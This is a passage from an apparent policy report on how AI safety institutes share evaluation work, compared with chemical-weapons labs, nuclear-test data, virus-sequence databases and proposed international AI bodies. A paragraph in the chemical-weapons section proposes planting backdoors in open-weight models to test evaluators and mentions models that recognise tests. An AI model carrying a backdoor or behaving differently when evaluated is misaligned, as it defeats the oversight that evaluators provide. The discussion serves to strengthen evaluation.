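More computing power would not have helped every project. The Barcelona team needed only one ordinary graphics card to test its ultrasound model on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Staff from those hospitals became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper does not mention them having a role in the design or analysis. SAfriSenti's team had no outside funding and managed with university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

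### Limits of the published record

Work listed as "not documented" may still have happened, because a joint report may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. Such a report also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to specialise in languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to interview participants.

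Some of the researchers' results depend on how they define independence. They include the ability to repeat a test, so an evaluator without its own infrastructure cannot score highly. A foundation grant paid for Sunbird's computing power, and free Microsoft credits paid for Lelapa's. The researchers count the grant as Sunbird's own resource because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but they count the credits as only partly Lelapa's. Both will run out, so the gap between "high" and "partial" independence may be smaller than it looks.

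Classifying the tasks also involved judgement. Adan and colleagues credit both France and Kenya with new tasks in the agent exercise, but Seah and colleagues report that France's contribution came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark.

Adan and colleagues also note that the automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the scoring. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the results of the earlier exercise are a reason to doubt that it did. In that exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, even though Japan co-led it, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement rates above 5%.

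### Efficiency and dependence

Dividing the work has practical advantages. When one institute runs every language on the same software, differences in setup are less likely to distort the comparison. Each institute can concentrate on the languages its staff know. In the agent exercise, annotating one language meant reading about 312 records, which a small team can manage. A single institute would not easily find fluent readers for all nine languages. Ten separate testing platforms would also cost more and might produce results that nobody could compare.

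When a new model comes out, an institute that only annotated the last joint test may have to wait for a better-equipped partner to run it again. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. The few better-equipped members also gain most of the experience of fixing broken tools and choosing settings, which makes them the obvious leaders of the next exercise.

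The leading institutes partly determine how dependent the others become. After the multilingual exercise, Singapore published the prompts and scoring methods through Moonshot, and both tested models had public weights. Kenya could therefore repeat that test if it had the computing power, even without a formal right to do so. For the agent exercise, Adan and colleagues found no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the material.

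They recommend that every participant lead at least one category of tasks, including its scoring, and receive model access and computing power directly. This would make the results harder to compare, but two institutes could run the same sample of tasks to limit this problem. The third exercise already allowed something similar, since France and South Korea ran their own variations alongside the common test. The existing division of work was probably sensible for a single exercise, but making it permanent would leave some members unable to check the others' results.

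### The 2026 best practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the network's document is meant for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The network's document covers existing tests, mainly those that measure what a model can do.

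Some of its advice would have strengthened the joint exercises. It recommends several attempts at each question, because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The main fraud and leakage results came from one run. It also recommends starting with a small trial, which might have exposed the wrong file name before the full test, and keeping complete records of the automated judge's work as well as the tested model's.

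The document separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator scores them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may keep another from performing at its best. Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to automate the scoring, since automation can lead them to test skills that are easy to score instead of the ones they care about.

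The document does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist experts and "open-world" evaluations. These exclusions cover most of what the second and third exercises examined. The document gives no advice on translating tests or dividing work between institutes, and its bibliography of 27 works includes neither joint report. A Kenyan evaluator who wanted to adapt an English test for Kiswahili speakers would learn more from the exercise reports.

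Some companion articles by individual members go further. Singapore's article discusses how to test a complete AI product, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. After the Seoul meeting, AISI wrote that the members would next work on further best practices, especially for agents.

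## Older international systems for shared testing and data

When the Network finished its agent tests, its members had no documented right to repeat them or reuse the material. Governments have written rules on such rights before, covering chemical samples, readings used to detect nuclear explosions, and viruses. Those rules are old enough that some of their weaknesses are now clear.

### Chemical weapons: laboratories that prove their skill

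The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. When its inspectors need a sample analysed away from the site, for example after an alleged attack, they may use only laboratories that the OPCW has designated. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the same laboratories also support inspections of chemical plants and visits to storage depots.

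To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited by an internationally recognised body, have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have succeeded in its last three (OPCW, 2024). For each test, one laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the results. Participants do not know which relevant chemicals the samples contain, if any, and the possibilities are practically endless. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes the test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, where scientists get six samples and 15 days. The test also covers how a laboratory processes the samples, records who handled them and reports its findings.

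OPCW (2026) defines success as three A's, or two A's and one B, in the three most recent tests. This is a demanding standard. Suppose that a laboratory has an 80% chance of an A and a 15% chance of a B each time. Its chance of meeting the standard over three tests is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.15 = 0.80

A laboratory that earns an A or a B 95% of the time would therefore fall short in one out of every five sets of three tests. The OPCW may suspend a laboratory that fails or withdraw its designation. A bad grade counts until three newer ones have replaced it, which takes at least a year and a half at the usual pace of two tests a year.

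The OPCW has a separate scheme for biomedical samples. A laboratory has to pass two consecutive tests to qualify and loses its status if it fails a later one, according to Craig Brinkworth, who leads the Australian defence laboratory's verification team (Defence Connect, *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*).

This strictness means that few can take part. The OPCW acknowledges that designation requires specialised infrastructure and long-term investment. A country that cannot afford these has to trust other countries' laboratories, much as some members of the Network rely on Singapore and Britain to run their tests.

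AI safety institutes could borrow the OPCW's method. An organiser could hide a backdoor in an open-weight model, send copies to several evaluators, and grade them on whether they found it and how well they documented the search. This would measure an evaluator's skill more directly than a certificate or reputation does. But the test would go out of date faster than the OPCW's, because models change while a nerve agent's structure stays the same. An evaluator who found the backdoor in last year's model might miss one in a newer model that can recognise tests.

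### Nuclear tests: full access for governments, contracts for scientists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) shares data instead of samples. Its monitoring system has more than 300 facilities, which record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna analyses the readings and sends member states both the raw data and the analysis.

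According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the member states. Each state has a right to all the data and makes its own final judgement about whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. A government that distrusts the centre's analysis can therefore analyse the raw readings itself. The equivalent in AI testing would be a right to the full transcripts of a joint test, not only the scores.

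Many governments could make little use of this right without help. The CTBTO runs a programme that sets up secure accounts, encourages countries to designate national data centres, trains their staff and installs computer systems, particularly in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. An AI safety institute would run into the same problem if it gave Kenya complete test logs without the computers or training to analyse them.

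Scientists outside government have to apply for monitoring data. CTBTO's *vDec* describes the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, which gives organisations data for approved scientific projects and lets them publish their findings. CTBTO staff review each request and tell applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response. Successful applicants sign a free contract with legal conditions. CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* limits access to research that helps develop the monitoring system or the data centre, and to the purposes listed in the contract. Scientists whose research falls outside those purposes may be unable to get the data.

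Researchers have used the data to study climate change, tsunamis and the spread of radiation. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, a conference abstract from 2018, argues that this work also helps the CTBTO with its main task, because scientists who study earthquakes or whales in the same recordings get better at telling explosions from background noise, and because more users notice more faults in the data. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a presentation of the programme and includes no comparison with a closed archive.

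A wait of up to four weeks would be too long for testing an unreleased model, since outside evaluators often get about a week. It would matter much less for an archive of old evaluation logs, but an institute would first have to remove hazardous answers from the logs. The CTBTO rarely has this problem, because recordings of explosions are of little use for causing one.

### Influenza viruses in exchange for vaccines

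Laboratories around the world send influenza viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), so scientists can track how the viruses change and companies can make vaccines. For a long time, countries that sent viruses had no claim to the vaccines. According to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu in 2006. Its government objected that foreign companies would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford.

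WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, and laboratories in WHO's network pass them on under a standard contract. Companies that want the viruses sign a different contract and promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccine production for WHO to distribute. This gives a country that shares a virus a better chance of getting the vaccine made from it.

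The exchange covers only influenza, so it did nothing for countries that shared the coronavirus in 2020. Its contracts also apply to physical samples, while modern laboratories can often work from a virus's genetic sequence. A company that downloads the sequence may never need to request the sample, so it may never have to sign a contract.

### Open sequence databases and GISAID

Anyone can download sequences from GenBank and the other open databases without giving their name. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus in a public database. David Reddy, who heads an international association of drug manufacturers, credits this early access with helping scientists develop a vaccine so quickly (quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, an NPR story, 2026).

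Anonymous access also prevents contributors from finding out what happened to their data. *Open access or open extraction?*, a promoted opinion article by De Lima Campos and Sylvester, describes a public laboratory in Brazil that uploads a sequence within hours at its own expense. Nobody records who downloads the sequence or which products it helps to create. The two researchers, from Brazil and Namibia, argue that a country cannot claim its share of the benefits without such a record.

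GISAID, a database launched in 2008 for influenza sequences, offers contributors more protection. Users don't need scientific credentials, but they have to identify themselves and accept an agreement. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the virus and make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory that took the sample. They may not restrict the data, for example by including a sequence in a patent application, or share it with anyone who has not registered. Contributors keep any rights they had. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against Next Flu Pandemic* (2016), experts in licensing media content developed the agreement.

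Indonesia, which had refused to send samples to WHO, was one of the first countries to share data through GISAID. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reported that by March 2021 the database held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries and was by far the largest of its kind. This suggests that credit and control persuade some countries to share, but it does not prove it. Laboratories everywhere were sequencing more viruses during the pandemic, and nobody knows how many would have used an open database if GISAID had not existed.

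The same rules make research slower and harder to check. Some users had to download files in small batches while others, with GISAID's approval, received the whole collection. Scientists who publish a finding cannot attach the sequences behind it, so every reader who wants to repeat the analysis has to register. Even registered users cannot get the raw output of sequencing machines from GISAID, because laboratories post only finished genomes there, according to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. Researchers need the raw output to tell a real mutation from an error in putting the genome together.

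### Disputes over who may use GISAID

GISAID's most damaging disputes have concerned its power to suspend users' access. In 2023 the journal *Science* reported that researchers had lost access after criticising the database. GISAID denied any retaliation and promised to make its operations clearer, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*. GISAID also suspended researchers who wrote a report on the origins of COVID-19. A spokesperson told Science Chronicle (2025) that they had published it knowing that this would break the access agreement. GISAID may suspend an account without warning if somebody has used it to share data outside the platform.

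A later dispute shows how an access rule can stop useful work even when nobody leaks anything. Nextstrain is a public website that displays how viruses evolve. From early 2020, GISAID supplied Trevor Bedford, one of Nextstrain's founders, with a regularly updated file of all its coronavirus sequences, but it stopped on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, report that GISAID cited limited resources and said too few people were downloading the data packages that Nextstrain prepared for other users. They answer that the file's main purpose was to update the website, which still had many daily visitors. They describe the packages as a by-product, created so that others could reproduce their work without breaking GISAID's ban on resharing.

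GISAID offered instead to run Nextstrain's software on its own computers and send back the finished family trees. Bedford and Neher declined because they change their software constantly and want to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's. But in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID claims that the developer accepted the offer and then never followed it up.

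An AI safety institute that runs outsiders' models on a private test set offers much the same arrangement. This may be enough for a researcher with a finished method, but it suits exploratory work poorly because every new attempt needs the host's help.

GISAID said it had also ended three other feeds. By its account, one scientist had shared login details, one dashboard had gone long periods without updates while still collecting data, and another had let anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses. If this is accurate, at least two of the decisions followed from GISAID's promise to contributors. All four people kept their ordinary accounts. COG-UK, outbreak.info and CoV-Spectrum, three projects discussed in GISAID's statement, joined Nextstrain in a public response. Outsiders have little way to tell who is right, because GISAID carries out the audits and its own Compliance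 Board reviewed the one appeal it mentions.

Nextstrain continues with data from the open databases, which hold little from the many countries that submit mostly to GISAID. Bedford and Neher (2026) explain in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that by February 2026 Nextstrain's founders assumed the GISAID feed would not return. An institute that vets its users could avoid some of this trouble by letting someone outside the institute hear appeals and by giving notice before it closes a feed that public services depend on.

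### The unfinished annex to the pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex would extend the bargain behind the influenza framework to other pathogens and to sequence data. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until members finish the annex. Members missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced an extension. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says that members reported significant progress after a ninth round of talks in November and scheduled three more sessions for January, February and March. The new target is May 2027.

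Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they do not want to make this a condition for using genetic data on viruses. One reason, according to Amber Scholz of Germany's Leibniz Institute, is that barriers around one data collection slow down research that combines it with another. To learn how a new virus enters human cells, for example, a scientist has to combine its genetic data with data on human proteins. Many lower-income countries want users to register and sign a contract before using the data, because they remember sharing data during COVID-19 and then waiting for vaccines.

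James Love, who directs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes to leave the data open and attach the conditions to products. A company could use any sequence but would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before selling the resulting vaccine in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, objects that countries would lose their leverage. If WHO approaches a company years after the download, she says, "they can just say no". Her objection is strongest for companies that can sell their whole supply outside the participating countries, because a company that needs those markets could not refuse so easily.

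Negotiators have also discussed a hybrid in which each country chooses between open and registered databases. Scientists already make this choice. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* describes how researchers used one platform, Pathoplexus, in two recent outbreaks. Researchers in Switzerland published a hantavirus sequence without conditions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers made their Ebola sequences public but restricted their use. The African Group has proposed a stricter model, reported in UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. States or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and a manufacturer would need separate agreements with WHO and with a country or regional hub.

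Supporters of open data propose meeting the demand for records by making access traceable. Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement, WHO needs a trustworthy viral database* recommends open access of this kind that still lets services such as Nextstrain collect data automatically. Negotiators broadly agree that each sequence should have a permanent identifier but disagree about its purpose. An identifier can connect a product to a sequence only if the company that made the product discloses which sequences it used.

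Negotiators also disagree about how soon countries should report dangerous pathogens. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, reports that some countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying one. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet. One delegate said that developing countries would not accept a duty to share early unless they also received benefits early.

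While the talks continue, the United States has been making its own deals, in which countries provide samples and data in exchange for health aid. It had signed nearly three dozen by late April 2026. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares the deals to termites in a house still under construction. The Network has a similar weakness, because a member with a private arrangement for early access to models has less need of common rules.

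### The three systems compared

Pathogen sharing takes two rows in the table because the influenza framework and GISAID protect contributors in different ways.

| System | Entry test | Reciprocity | Protection of contributors | Dangerous material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW laboratories | Accreditation and success in three consecutive tests | Laboratories keep taking tests and analyse samples when asked | Records of who handled each sample guard against tampering | Only designated laboratories analyse samples off site |
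| CTBTO data | Membership for states, project review for scientists | States receive all data, and scientists accept a free contract | States own the data and make the final judgement | The data offer little help to an attacker |
| WHO influenza framework | A place in the network for laboratories, a contract for companies | Companies promise vaccines or other benefits | Standard contracts give countries a claim to benefits | Recipients have to handle live viruses safely |
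| GISAID | Registration and identification | Users credit laboratories and try to collaborate with them | Contributors keep their rights, and GISAID can suspend users | Every registered user can see the sequences |

GISAID's identity check protects credit and ownership, but it does not stop a user with bad intentions from registering. GISAID could identify that user only after the misuse. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* (2026) reports a related warning from scientists and civil society groups, who said in February 2026 that the draft pandemic annex put speed ahead of safeguards against misuse. An institute that used GISAID's registration system for a set of hazardous biology questions could list suspects after a leak but would have little means of preventing one.

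The OPCW restricts dangerous material to qualified people, which works partly because a laboratory cannot email a chemical sample to others. A question set is dangerous, like a chemical sample, but as easy to copy as a virus sequence. Skill tests and contracts would both help protect it, but neither could undo a leak.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

People who propose a global AI body have mostly looked to a different model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In 2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, suggested an equivalent for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the idea in detail.

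Belfield's proposed agency would copy all three of the IAEA's tasks: it would write safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The national institutes would begin by testing models and agreeing on methods through the Network. Governments would settle risk thresholds at AI summits. The agency would then compare companies' published promises with independent findings, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

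Auditors could do some of the monitoring remotely by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with a training run that the company had not reported. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. Countries would have a strong reason to cooperate, because under a related agreement those without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

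Private ownership makes inspection difficult because an inspector who examines a model could expose trade secrets worth billions. Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor the hardware instead of the model, and that there is little hardware to monitor. Only five to ten companies matter, and many steps in the supply chain for AI chips depend on one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under export control. The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants are also evidence that private industry can accept international inspectors. But those inspectors act under a treaty, whereas most AI safety institutes still need a company's permission.

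Copying is a harder problem, because a thief can take a copy of a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. Critics of the IAEA comparison argued that AI is intangible software, but Belfield replies that training a model is a very physical process. If training runs keep growing at the current rate, the largest in 2030 will use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's did and would be difficult to hide, since they will draw five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

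The reply is convincing about training but barely covers what happens to the finished model. An agency that counted every chip in the world could still miss a stolen copy of the model. Belfield does want much better security for model weights. He noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the one that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He also concedes that his whole case weakens if more computing stops producing better models, algorithms become much more efficient, or developers learn to spread training over many sites.

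AI also changes much faster than the IAEA developed. The agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the full system took decades to build. The British institute had results for GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after the release of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Belfield considers gradual growth a strength, since each step is useful without the next, and an AI agency could set rules for training and testing that do not depend on a particular model. This would work for reporting and security rules, but rules about particular abilities would need constant revision, and an agency that needs dozens of governments to agree is unlikely to revise them quickly.

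Critics also doubted that governments agreed enough about the danger to create such a body, as they had for nuclear energy in 1957. Belfield saw remarkable agreement in 2024 and expected the institutes' tests to supply any missing evidence. This reply is weaker now, because governments may well agree that a risk exists and still refuse to share the evidence for it. The American center has since stopped publishing its research, and the White House has delayed even Britain's access to new models.

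The IAEA has a mixed record. Belfield cites assessments that call it remarkably successful, and 178 countries have joined, but one critic thought it had already failed as a model. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

A proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, would place fewer demands on companies. It would create a body like the International Civil Aviation Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's would monitor individual firms and data centres. Inspectors would check whether a country's regulator is doing its work properly, so they would rarely need to see a private model. However, a country with a lenient or poorly informed regulator might still meet the formal requirements and be certified.

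### A CERN or a climate panel for AI

The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and their scientists publish the results. In a CERN for AI, governments would likewise buy computing power together and use it to train models, test them, or both. The members would own any models they trained, so the laboratory could study those models without a company's permission.

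An AI laboratory could not safely be as open as CERN. Nobody can misuse a measurement of the Higgs boson, but publishing the weights of a very capable model would also give them to attackers. Belfield's plan for a joint project avoids this risk by giving up openness. The United States, its allies and private companies would combine the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be more legitimate and secure than rival efforts by single companies or countries. That may be so, but countries outside the alliance would gain little of what CERN offers its members. Physicists can also use an accelerator for decades, whereas a model may be outdated before a committee of governments approves the next one.

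A shared laboratory that only tested models would be cheaper and would suit the Network better. Members without their own computing power could rerun joint tests there on open-weight models. For closed models, the laboratory would still depend on the developers for access.

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assess published studies, and governments approve the summaries. The panel does no research of its own. Similar reports already exist for AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, starting with an interim version for the 2024 Seoul summit. Belfield expected the United Nations to take over some of this work. A panel of this kind is relatively easy to copy because it needs no inspectors and cannot leak models, since it never handles them.

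An AI panel modeled on the IPCC would have difficulty getting evidence. Climate scientists can use temperature records that governments collect and publish, while AI companies own many of the most important measurements and choose which to release. The IPCC also takes years over each major assessment, and an AI report produced that slowly would cover models no longer on the market. Supporters of a panel can answer that it could publish shorter and more frequent reports, and that even a slightly outdated report gives rival governments the same facts to argue about. Belfield points out that China took part in the summits that discussed Bengio's work. A panel could also record which results the companies and institutes had declined to share, although it would have no power to obtain them.

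## Measured effects of access rules on who does research

Nobody knows how much research GISAID's terms encouraged or prevented, because there is no comparable pandemic without them. Researchers in other fields have been able to compare materials that became easier to access with similar ones whose access changed less or not at all. Four such studies cover laboratory mice, human genes, collections of biological materials and satellite images. In all four, easier access led to more research. Evidence about who did the extra research is more limited and comes mostly from the studies of mice and satellite images.

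### How to separate access from everything else

A count before and after a rule changes can mislead, because research in most fields grows anyway. A method called difference in differences corrects for this with a comparison group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an example with invented numbers, a company drops its restrictions on one group of mice, and papers using them rise from 100 a year to 150. Over the same period, papers using similar mice that were always available rise from 100 a year to 120. The estimated effect is (150 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 30 papers a year. Without the change, papers using the first group would presumably have risen to 120 a year, so easier access added 25%.

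When the groups differ in size, the estimated effect depends on whether researchers compare numbers or percentages. If the group being studied grew from 100 papers to 150 and the comparison group grew from 200 to 240, subtracting one increase from the other would give an effect of 10 papers. Dividing one growth ratio by the other (1.5 ÷ 1.2) would still give 25%.

The method assumes that both groups would have grown alike if the rule had stayed the same. Researchers can check whether the groups grew alike before the change, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The estimate is also too high if laboratories switch from the comparison mice to the newly available ones, because each paper that moves counts twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. If 10 papers in the first example had moved, the real increase in research would be 10 papers instead of 30.

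### Three changes in access

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied mice genetically engineered for research on cancer and other diseases. DuPont controlled the patents on two of the engineering methods, Cre-lox and Onco. Researchers who wanted these mice were supposed to get a licence, report their progress to DuPont every year and give it a share of the revenue from any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that removed these conditions for academics, who then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Mice made with a third method, knock-out, had been openly available all along because the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

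Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied human genes. The company Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001, while the publicly funded Human Genome Project was still working on its own. Celera sold its data to drug companies and universities until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took up to two years. Academics could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research, but anyone with a commercial purpose had to negotiate a licence.

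The satellite images come from Landsat, an American programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. A private operator took over in 1985, charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images with one another. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that an average study needed at least six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

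| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Research counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice | 2,041 knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations | Citations, 1993–2006 |
| Williams | 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced | Up to 26,200 other genes | Publications, 2001–2009, and diagnostic tests |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Areas with many clear images by 1985 | Areas with few clear images by 1985 | About 24,000 publications, 1975–2005 |

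The satellite comparison is less direct than the other two, because the price fell for every area. Nagaraj and colleagues reasoned that cheaper images would help most in areas with many images for sale.

### Effects on the amount of research

Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so Murray and colleagues measured use by counting citations. After allowing two years for new work to reach print, they found that citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers were 30% higher than expected from the comparison group's record. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 47%. The effect was 22% over the next three years and 43% after that, so the agreements did more than release a backlog of delayed projects. Citations from 50 leading journals rose by 41%, which is some evidence that the additional papers were not mainly weak ones.

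Williams first compared Celera's genes with the other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were in use in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But this comparison was biased against Celera, because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical value, which were likely to attract more research anyway.

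Williams therefore followed the same genes before and after they entered the public domain. Celera's restrictions were associated with 0.11 fewer publications per gene per year, or about 45% of the average. Her third test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had similar publication records before 2001. They soon had similar numbers of publications per year again, but scientists continued to know less about the genes that had become public later. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each year of restriction. She estimates the overall reduction in research and product development at 20% to 30%.

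The size of the reduction is surprising, since academics could use the data for free. Williams thinks the commercial terms probably caused it. A company that develops a diagnostic test before it agrees on a licence has already spent its money, so the owner of the gene data can demand a high price. The company could negotiate first, but only 23% of licensing agreements in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries came before the development work. An AI developer that gives evaluators free access but reserves rights over what they publish might discourage them in a similar way.

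The satellite estimates are the largest. After 1995, publications about areas with many images roughly tripled relative to other areas, and the number with more than 100 citations rose sixfold. This does not mean that Landsat research as a whole tripled. The starting rates were also very low, averaging 0.15 publications per area per year and one highly cited publication per year for every 500 or so areas. Nagaraj and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out China, where science was growing quickly, and when they compared Landsat papers with other papers in earth and environmental science. Further changes in access in 1999 and 2001 also had an effect. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes a rapid expansion of scientific and practical uses after the government put the images online for free in 2008, but this is weaker evidence because there was no comparison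 group.

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, public collections that MIT News compares to "living libraries" for life scientists. In *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), a presentation of this work, they argued that scientists have to reinvent earlier discoveries without affordable access to the originals. Murray and colleagues, including Stern, based their method on this study and describe the centres' effect on later research as significant and positive. The result is harder to apply to a simple change in access terms, because a good collection also improves the material. Stern told MIT News that such collections make the next generation of results more precise as well as cheaper. The nearest equivalent in AI testing would be a well-maintained archive of tests, not just a folder of files that anyone may download.

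The studies support one another to some extent. Williams notes that her estimates are close to those for the mice, and Murray and colleagues reached similar conclusions about newcomers and variety in the version they published in 2016. But researchers probably choose to study rules that had caused complaints, as DuPont's certainly had, so the average access rule may do less harm. Some of the extra work may also have replaced other research. Murray and colleagues believe that scientists deterred by the licences worked on different projects in the meantime, and nobody has measured what happened to those projects once the mice became available.

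### Who did the extra research

Most of the growth in mouse research came from people who had not used the mouse in question before. Citations by new senior authors rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. Similarly, citations from new institutions rose by 27%, and those from earlier ones rose by 13%.

Here "new" only means that the senior author had never cited that mouse before. An experienced mouse geneticist at Harvard would count as new the first time she cited a Cre-lox mouse. The figures therefore show that more laboratories used each mouse, but not that poorer laboratories caught up with richer ones. For Cre-lox mice alone, citations by new authors rose by 65%, but the confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 145%, because the sample contained only 28 of these mice.

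The satellite study has better evidence on inequality. When images were expensive, most researchers who published Landsat papers worked in the United States and Western Europe. After 1995, many more came from South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China. Most of the growth came from outside the top 50 universities and from non-rich countries, and the differences between these groups were statistically significant.

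The study's categories are broad, however. The lower-ranked universities in its main comparison were still among the top 200 in the world, so it offers little evidence about small colleges. Nagaraj and colleagues also assigned each international paper to the income group of the poorest country represented among its authors. A paper that an American team designed and wrote with one Kenyan co-author would therefore count towards Kenya's income group. The Network's joint tests showed that taking part in a project can be very different from controlling it.

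Williams counted publications and diagnostic tests, so her results are evidence of how much research was done on Celera's genes, but not of whether newcomers or established scientists avoided them. Nagaraj and colleagues cite later work in the life sciences which found that access alone may not lead to publications, because scientists also need experience and resources.

### Effects on the variety of research

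Murray and colleagues measured variety using the keywords that a citation database assigned to each paper, so authors could not make their work look more original by choosing unusual ones. After the agreements, the number of keywords that had never before appeared in connection with a mouse rose by 26%. The number of familiar keywords fell slightly, but this could be due to chance. According to the American Economic Association's summary, papers citing an older mouse normally cover increasingly familiar subjects. This continued for the knock-out mice, but new subjects became more common in work on the Cre-lox and Onco mice.

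The kind of research that grew depended on which restriction the agreement removed. No public repository supplied Cre-lox mice before 1998, so the agreement mainly made them easier to get. Citations in basic research journals then more than doubled, while those in applied journals did not change. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, was already distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont's patent, so for these mice the agreement mainly removed DuPont's claims on later products. Citations then rose by 57% in applied journals but not significantly in basic ones. An institute that wants more exploratory research might therefore start by making its material easier to obtain, while one that wants companies to use its tests might look first at the licence.

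The satellite study found that research spread to new places as well as new subjects. Authors who had not used Landsat during the expensive years introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 by earlier users. This was partly because newcomers published more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new location. Newcomers also tended to study places closer to home. Outside the United States, they worked on average 3,196 km from the places they were first to study. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that the average distance would have been 5,799 km if earlier users had covered the same places.

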